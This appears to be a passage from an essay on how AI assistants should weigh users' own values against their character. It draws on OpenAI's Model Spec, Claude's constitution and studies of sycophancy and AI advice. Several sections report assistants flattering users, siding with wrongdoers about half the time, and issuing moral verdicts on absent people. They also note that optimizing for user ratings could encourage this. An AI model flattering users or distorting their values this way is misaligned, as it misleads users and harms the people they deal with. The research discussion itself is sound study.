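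If Marta feels guilty about her father, GPT has a reason to mention him. If she is content, telling her more about him would not change her mind, so her deeper commitments give GPT no reason to object. GPT might still mention her sister, because OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. It would do so for the sister's sake, like a value-fulfillment helper who tells Marta that the move is unfair.

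Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and give the model no guidance on difficult cases. The angry email example seems open to the same complaint, since most people have sent one and regretted it. It is harder to say how likely or how serious Marta's regret about her move would have to be before GPT should interrupt a request about visas.

### Why OpenAI stops short of improving people

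Of OpenAI's values, human agency is closest to an aim of improving the user. Newsroom America reports that it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This resembles the Socratic assistant, because OpenAI wants people to become better at making choices without telling them which choices are good. In the previous version, OpenAI also told its models to love humanity and be curious. It has since cut back this guidance, along with most of its rules on style. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because loving humanity is not really a matter of style. But these were traits for the model itself, so cutting them back did not change what it should want for its users.

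OpenAI explains its restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which it wrote before the October update. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about society's good, but the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that tried to give its users a good character, because the company would have to decide for everyone what a good daughter owes her father.

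This is a strong reason for caution, but OpenAI still influences the decision because it writes the defaults, and most people never change defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection.

Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, also influence how the assistant helps, which neither Aristotle nor Tiberius had to consider. Developers can direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and users can direct it within the developers' limits. A relocation company, for example, might tell its assistant to discuss only visas and housing. The assistant would then be helping Marta partly by the company's standard, and she might not know why her father never came up.

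The Spec defers to users, but it is strict about flattery. Newsroom America reports that GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and that it should not infer such a wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. So Marta can ask for the best case for going, but GPT should not give her a one-sided answer just because she sounds eager to go.

### Finding out what a user values

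An assistant that helps people by their own values has to learn what those values are. Many assistants can now draw on past conversations, files and stored memories, and the new Spec includes rules for using them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes several:

- GPT should not use or mention something about a user merely because it has the information.
- It should not treat a request made once, in a particular situation, as a lasting preference unless the user says that it is one.
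- It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask.
- Preferences that it infers from context never outrank explicit instructions from someone with the same or greater authority.

The rule about single requests fits Tiberius's distinction between wanting something and valuing it. If Marta wrote one evening that she never wanted to see her family again, she may have had a bad phone call. An assistant that stored the remark as one of her values would give her worse advice for months. The rule about inference guards against forgetting that one's picture of someone is partly a guess, a mistake that human friends also make.

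These rules also limit how an assistant can act on what it notices about a user's feelings. Suppose Marta mentioned in March that she sleeps badly after her sister calls, and in June she asks for a list of flats abroad. GPT could ask whether the calls are on her mind, if the remark seems relevant enough. It should not quietly give her a worse list on the assumption that she secretly wants to stay. Cornelißen reports that GPT should also answer fully and accurately when users ask how it has used what it knows about them, so Marta could ask why it brought up her sister.

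OpenAI also wants GPT to avoid sharing personal information where it doesn't belong. In one of its examples, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not mention this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Similarly, GPT could consider the father's illness when advising Marta about dates but leave it out of her letter to the firm. Most people expect this discretion from a friend without having to ask for it.

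### Questioning the decision itself

Both companies let an assistant raise something the user hasn't asked about, but leave it a good deal of discretion over when. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks for more initiative when the stakes are high. The assistant should say how important the decision seems and ask whether the person is approaching it in the right way, for example whether she should consult more people, find out more or consider other options. Forethought found that current AI systems often went straight into a detailed analysis when they could have recognized that they knew too little to help.

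That mistake seems easy to make with Marta's request. She asks about visas and flats, and an assistant can write several pages on both without learning that her father is ill. Either kind of helper could ask her, in one sentence, who else the move affects, and a value-fulfillment helper would learn a good deal from her answer about what she cares about.

Forethought also suggests that an assistant should sometimes raise an important ethical consideration that the person has missed or underrated, without pressing them to act on it. This goes beyond value-fulfillment helping because the assistant needs no evidence that the person already cares about the consideration. It still falls short of the character model, because the assistant would mention the sister to improve the decision, not to make Marta less selfish.

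| Design | Whose standard decides what benefits the user | Grounds for questioning a value | Is the user's character an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial moral advisor | The user's stated principles | Wrong facts or inconsistency | No |
| Socratic assistant | The user's own reasoning | Unclear ideas, bias or weak arguments | Only her skill in moral reasoning |
| VanderWeele and Teubner | A list of goods for everyone | It gets in the way of one of those goods | Yes, as one good among six |
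| Claude's constitution | Mostly the user's, plus general wisdom about what is good for people | Her long-term well-being, or an apparent mistake | Claude may support her growth but should not moralize |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | What matters to the user | Overlooked facts and consequences, or her deeper commitments | Only her ability to choose for herself |

### What assistants do in practice

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and no developer can be sure that its models will follow its published principles. In 2025 Anthropic published *Values in the Wild*, a study of the values Claude expressed in ordinary use. The researchers started with 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week that February and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for more than factual answers. They used Claude to identify the values in each conversation and to classify how it had responded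 to the user's values.

Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28% of these conversations. In 6.6%, it reframed them by acknowledging them and adding another perspective, and in 3% it strongly resisted them. Reframing was most common when people asked for advice about their feelings or relationships. Strong resistance usually came when someone wanted unethical content.

This looks more like value-fulfillment helping than the character model, since Claude supported people far more often than it challenged them. But most people's values are harmless most of the time, so a character friend would support them often too. The researchers also recognized that strong support can be flattery. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether Claude passed over a conflict with something else the user cared about, which a single conversation often does not show.

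The figures for reframing have a similar limit. If Claude told an ambitious engineer that family also matters, it might have been drawing on her own remarks about missing her father or applying a general view of what matters in life. Both responses could count as reframing, but Tiberius's helper would challenge a value only in the first way. The study also predates the January 2026 constitution and the current Claude models.

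In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic's researchers checked about 1.5 million conversations for a more serious problem, the risk that Claude would distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one of their examples, someone asks for advice about trouble with a partner, and the assistant tells them to put protecting themselves ahead of talking to the partner, whether or not those are their priorities. The researchers found a severe risk of distorting value judgments in roughly one conversation in 2,000.

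What the assistant does in that example is wrong under both models of helping, because it replaces the person's priorities with others that may not even be better. The study gives some idea of how often Claude interferes too much with people's values, but it did not count conversations in which Claude helped efficiently with a plan and never asked about the sick father.

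## What people accept from a helper and what does them good

If an assistant plans Marta's move without asking about her father, she might rate its help highly that evening but wish two years later that it had asked. We couldn't tell from either judgment whether the move made her life better.

A study of helping can measure three outcomes. Liking is how a person rates the help at the time. Later endorsement is whether she is still glad of it once she knows how it turned out and what the helper did. Benefit is whether her life goes better because of it. Studies usually measure only one or two of these.

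A man may resent a friend who tells him he drinks too much, then thank the friend a year later. The reverse happened to the volunteers in *LLMs as Oracles*, who regretted how much they had relied on AI. People's later approval of help is usually better evidence that it did them good than whether they liked it at the time, but people also come to accept decisions that harmed them.

Benefit is the hardest to measure. Researchers mostly use questionnaires about mood, satisfaction and symptoms. Tiberius would accept the answers as evidence, but would also ask whether the person was succeeding at what she valued. Aristotle would ask what kind of person she was becoming. The contented Marta would score well on most of these questionnaires, so her scores can't settle the dispute about her.

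### Partners who bring out an ideal self

Much of the research on how people change each other concerns couples. The psychologists Stephen Drigotas and Caryl Rusbult, with several colleagues, described the "Michelangelo phenomenon," in which someone's partner helps her become more like her ideal self, the person she would most like to be. The name refers to Michelangelo, who supposedly thought of sculpting as chipping away stone to free the ideal figure inside it.

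*Sculpted by Love* gives the example of Mia, who wants to be a confident public speaker. Her partner sees her as a good speaker, encourages her to speak up, and applauds when she does. Over time, she becomes more like the speaker she wanted to be.

Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues found in four studies that this kind of affirmation was strongly associated with people's movement toward their ideal selves (*Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, 1999). Drigotas later found that dating people whose partners affirmed their ideals also reported better personal well-being (*The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being*, 2002). He checked two months later which couples had broken up, but otherwise relied on answers collected at one time.

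*The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) reports four further studies in which likeness helped, much as Aristotle would have expected. Partners affirmed each other more when each already had key parts of the other's ideal self. A confident partner, for example, may be especially good at bringing out Mia's confidence.

Rusbult and her colleagues contrast this with the Pygmalion phenomenon, named after the mythical sculptor who fell in love with a statue he had made to his own taste. A Pygmalion partner draws someone toward the partner's own ideal. If Mia's partner wanted her to be quieter, he might praise her whenever she let other people talk.

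A Michelangelo partner is much like a value-fulfillment helper. A character friend wants Marta to be a better daughter for her own good, not to suit his taste, so he is not simply a Pygmalion. He would also help anyone whose ideal self was honest and generous to become that person. But the contented Marta's ideal self is a celebrated engineer. If her friend kept praising her rare visits to her father, he might seem to her much like a Pygmalion, whatever his motives.

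These studies cannot show that affirmation causes the change. People who are happy with their partners may describe both their partners and themselves more generously, and someone who is already improving may give her partner some of the credit. The studies also favor Tiberius's model because they measure success as movement toward the person's own ideal, even if that ideal is to be feared at work.

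*Personal Growth Through Products and Brands* extends the idea from partners to products, which suggests that an AI assistant might play a similar part. It could help Mia rehearse a speech and tell her which passages people at the back would not hear. Telling her that she was already a wonderful speaker would help her much less. Partners in the Michelangelo studies affirmed the person someone wanted to be, and flattering Mia about how she speaks now would not do that.

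### Do people want to be more moral?

A character friend could help people more easily if they already wanted to improve their characters. People do want to change in some ways. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness.

For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and report how much they wanted to change each one. They asked 958 others who knew these people well the same questions about them. Both groups were less interested in changing traits like honesty, compassion and fairness than in changing traits like anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin accounted for current trait levels, so it was not just because people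 already considered themselves honest.

People who knew the participants well mostly wanted them to be calmer or get more done. This is more surprising, because Aristotle would expect a good friend to care more about someone's honesty than about her nerves. London Business School, describing research by Berman and Sun, reports that people want others to be good but seem less interested in developing their own goodness. Perhaps people look for goodness when they choose their friends, and stop worrying about it once they find someone whose character they can accept. That would fit both findings.

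Sun and other colleagues later asked 952 people what they would like to change about themselves to become morally better (WashU, *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*). People were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, others (PsyPost, 2023). So Marta might listen more readily if a friend told her that seeing more of her father would improve her own life than if the friend talked about her sister. But the friend may not be able to say this honestly to the contented Marta.

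Both studies are about what people want, and nobody in them received any help. Someone with little interest in becoming fairer might still be grateful to a friend who made her fairer. The later study, as its researchers point out, asked about improvements people felt motivated to make, not ones they were already attempting.

People do not automatically reject moral advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. An assistant that told Marta she owed her father more would need to give her a good reason.

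### Seeing one's own values in someone else

A helper who avoids moral advice and works from the other person's values has to identify those values correctly, and people may not do this impartially. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied beliefs about the "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. Observers were more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they considered good than in behavior they considered bad, so their judgments depended partly on their own moral values.

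The two original experiments had only 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. The participants read very short stories about people who changed, and rated on a nine-point scale how much each change reflected the person's true self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23.

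Other stories described changes that liberals or conservatives would favor, such as a greedy person becoming generous or an atheist becoming religious. Liberal participants rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative ones 4.89. Conservative participants rated the conservative changes 6.63 and the liberal ones 5.57. This effect was much larger than in the original experiment.

The bias also extends to judgments about values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses earlier findings that people's beliefs about what someone values depend on whether they themselves approve of that person's behavior. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports the same bias in several cultures and even in misanthropes.

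A secular friend of Joe, the gay evangelical Christian, may think the real Joe is the one who wants a boyfriend, while someone from his church may think the real Joe is the believer. Both could try to help Joe live by his deepest values and push him in opposite directions. Such a helper may picture Joe's situation quite accurately, unlike someone with the egocentric bias Tiberius warns about, but still assume that deep down he agrees with her.

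Friends could read their own values into Marta's bad nights in the same way. A friend who puts family first will probably see them as her conscience, and an ambitious friend may see them as nerves about the move. Either might believe he was helping her toward her own ideals when he was really pushing her toward his. The character friend can have this bias too, but he openly says he thinks Marta's priorities are wrong, so she knows she is hearing his opinion. A mistaken value-fulfillment helper presents his own opinion as hers, which is harder for her to notice.

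Participants in the replication knew almost nothing about the people they judged. Lee and Feldman asked them to imagine someone different from themselves in almost every way. A friend of twenty years has far more evidence and may be less biased. But an assistant that has just received its first message from Marta is closer to the participants in how little it knows. If language models have absorbed the same habit from human writing, which these experiments did not test, an assistant could make this mistake too. It can reduce the risk by asking Marta what she thinks the bad nights mean.

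### Advice that takes the user's side

Assistants often make the simpler mistake of approving of whatever the user has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models available in 2025 and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer did behave badly, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

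To test how this affects users, the researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with an AI system for eight rounds. About half talked to a version that approved of what they had done, and the rest to a version that disapproved. Afterward, people who had received approval rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior.

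Participants also rated the approving version's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. In further experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict, read a reply, and then wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

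Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence. In one experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but approval affected both groups' judgments about the conflict to a similar degree.

This is good evidence that people like approval and that it can change their minds. It is weaker evidence on whether approval harms them, because the researchers only measured intentions immediately afterward. They did not find out who later apologized, whether apologizing helped, or whether participants were glad of the advice a month later. Some participants may also have been right not to apologize, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live conversations.

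The disapproving assistant was not much like a character friend. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" before it knew what the user had done, whereas a real friend would want to hear the story first. People's preference for the flattering assistant over the disapproving one is therefore weak evidence of how they would receive tactful criticism. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

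The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's point of view, which matters for both models of helping. An assistant could leave out the other person without praising Marta, by discussing the move as if she had no sister. In an interview with Stanford University (2026), Myra Cheng worried that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, even though that friction can be good for relationships. Tiberius has much the same worry about chatbots as friends.

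### Three weeks with agreeable and challenging assistants

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral assistant and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of the same model, or to a group that used no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

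The agreeable assistant was meant to support the user's views, and the neutral one to present several perspectives without taking a side. The challenging one questioned the user's views and pointed out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. The researchers gave all three the same tone and formatting instructions, so that people would not prefer one just because it was friendlier.

People consistently liked the agreeable assistant most. They felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also came closer than the neutral group to being as willing to ask the AI for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family.

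The agreeable assistant did not make people feel more understood by other people or more open to being wrong than the neutral one did. People who used it were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. Their general mood was no different from that of the neutral or challenging groups. The researchers suggest that human company compared less well once an AI made people feel understood with so little effort.

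The difference was small after three weeks, and it could grow or disappear over a year. The assistant also had no memory of earlier chats, unlike assistants that remember their users. But the study used a neutral assistant for comparison, which makes its result easier to interpret than a comparison between approval and condemnation.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving version making people more apologetic, but the two experiments asked different questions, so this isn't certain.

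In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and chose which they wanted to continue talking to. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

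Nearly half of the participants preferred an assistant that did not simply agree with them. Participants chose after only three exchanges with each version, before any of the advice could have worked or failed. Someone who picked the agreeable assistant for comfort might have chosen differently a month after acting on its advice.

### What users approve of in ordinary conversations

Experiments give everyone the same kind of assistant, but outside them users often steer an assistant toward the answers they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports more findings from Anthropic's January 2026 study of how Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, a risk it calls "disempowerment potential". Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were considerably more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle.

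In some of these conversations, Claude went beyond flattery and gave firm moral verdicts on people it had heard about only from the user. It also wrote complete personal messages on matters that involved the user's values, and users seemed to send them word for word. In Marta's case, Claude might declare her sister selfish and write the message telling her sister so.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Training an assistant mainly to get high ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. That would be bad for value-fulfillment helping as well as the character model, because a verdict on Marta's sister may have nothing to do with what Marta cares about.

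The ratings measure liking and come only from users who chose to give them. A person who sent Claude's message to her sister might regret it a week later, but her rating from that evening would stay the same. The study also measured the potential for harm, so it can't show how many users were worse off. *Values in the Wild* has a similar gap because it counts how often Claude supported people's values but doesn't track how their plans turned out.

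### Does following AI advice improve people's lives?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran one of the few trials that followed up with people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,302 British adults. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers questioned everyone again two to three weeks later.

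About 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. More than 60% followed advice that the researchers classed as high or very high stakes, so people did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Of the three subjects, people followed career advice least often, at 65%.

The advice made no measurable difference to well-being two to three weeks later. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice were doing better than those who had not, but this was equally true of the hobby group. Those who followed the advice may have been more ready to make changes in general.

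At the follow-up, the researchers asked whether the advice people had followed made them feel better, which is close to measuring later endorsement. On average, the answers were no more positive for advice about problems than for suggestions about hobbies. But people can also endorse advice for reasons other than feeling better. If Marta had followed advice to ask a firm for a shorter contract so that she could return to her father, she might have been anxious for weeks and still thought the advice was good.

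Some participants' assistants received personal details about them, including their age and their answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher than that of participants whose assistants lacked these details. This fits Tiberius's view that helpers need to know the particular person. But the details were not a careful account of anyone's values, and even the personalized advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies.

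The trial can't show that AI advice is useless. It had no group that went without a conversation, and a chat about hobbies may do people some good for a while. Most of the problems were fairly minor, and the effects of a decision like Marta's could take years to appear. People also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

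Longer trials give mixed results:

- Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a month of conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional issues ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.
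- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports better results from Flourish, an app built to support well-being. In a trial with students at several institutions, it helped them maintain positive feelings such as calm, but did not reduce depression, anxiety or anger.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some had to discuss personal topics, some had to discuss other topics, and some could choose. As its title indicates, emotional support was better only for people who chose it, but the conversations changed people's preferences even when they had not.

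The last result makes it harder to judge help by whether people later endorse it. If a month of conversations changes whom people want to confide in, the help itself may have partly caused their approval. Marta could get used to discussing her father with an assistant, stop discussing him with her sister, and sincerely report that she preferred it that way. A researcher would need to know what she wanted before she started, and what her sister thought.

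### How to test the two models directly

We found no experiment, with either human or AI helpers, that directly compares character friendship with value-fulfillment helping. The closest is the comparison of agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, but none of the three follows either model. A value-fulfillment helper would point out contradictions, as the challenging assistant did, but only after finding out what the person cared about, and would support plans that already served those values. A character friend would also support good plans, but would criticize a bad one even if the person's reasoning had no flaw.

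Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people about to make a large decision, such as whether to move abroad. They would first ask each person about their values, feelings and circumstances, and ask a few relatives how they saw the situation. They would then randomly assign each person to one of two equally warm and well-informed assistants. One would raise only concerns that came from the person's own values. The other would also raise concerns about fairness, loyalty or generosity that the person did not share.

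Many participants would get the same advice from both, so the researchers would need plenty of people whose values were settled and somewhat selfish. Such people might not volunteer for a study about them.

Judging by existing research, participants would probably like the value-fulfillment assistant more at the time, since people are less interested in improving their honesty or fairness than in improving other traits. That assistant might be less popular than one that agreed with everyone, because it would sometimes tell people that their plans conflicted with something they cared about. Tiberius's interpersonal challenge leads to the same prediction, since even accurate criticism can make someone lose trust in a helper.

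Later endorsement is harder to predict. Some people who disliked hearing about their families might be grateful after a parent died, while others might still think the assistant had no business bringing the subject up. Participants would also have to learn how the assistant had chosen what to mention, because someone can't endorse a method she doesn't know about. The researchers could show each participant the concerns the other assistant would have raised and ask which assistant's concerns she would rather have heard.

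To measure benefit, researchers would have to follow people for years and ask whether they had succeeded at what they valued, how they felt from day to day, and whether relatives thought they had become kinder or more reliable. If one assistant did better on all of these measures, the result would be hard to dispute. But suppose the character assistant persuaded some people to stay near their parents, and those people became kinder but less satisfied with their lives. Tiberius would probably conclude that the advice had made them worse off, while Aristotle could say it had done them good.
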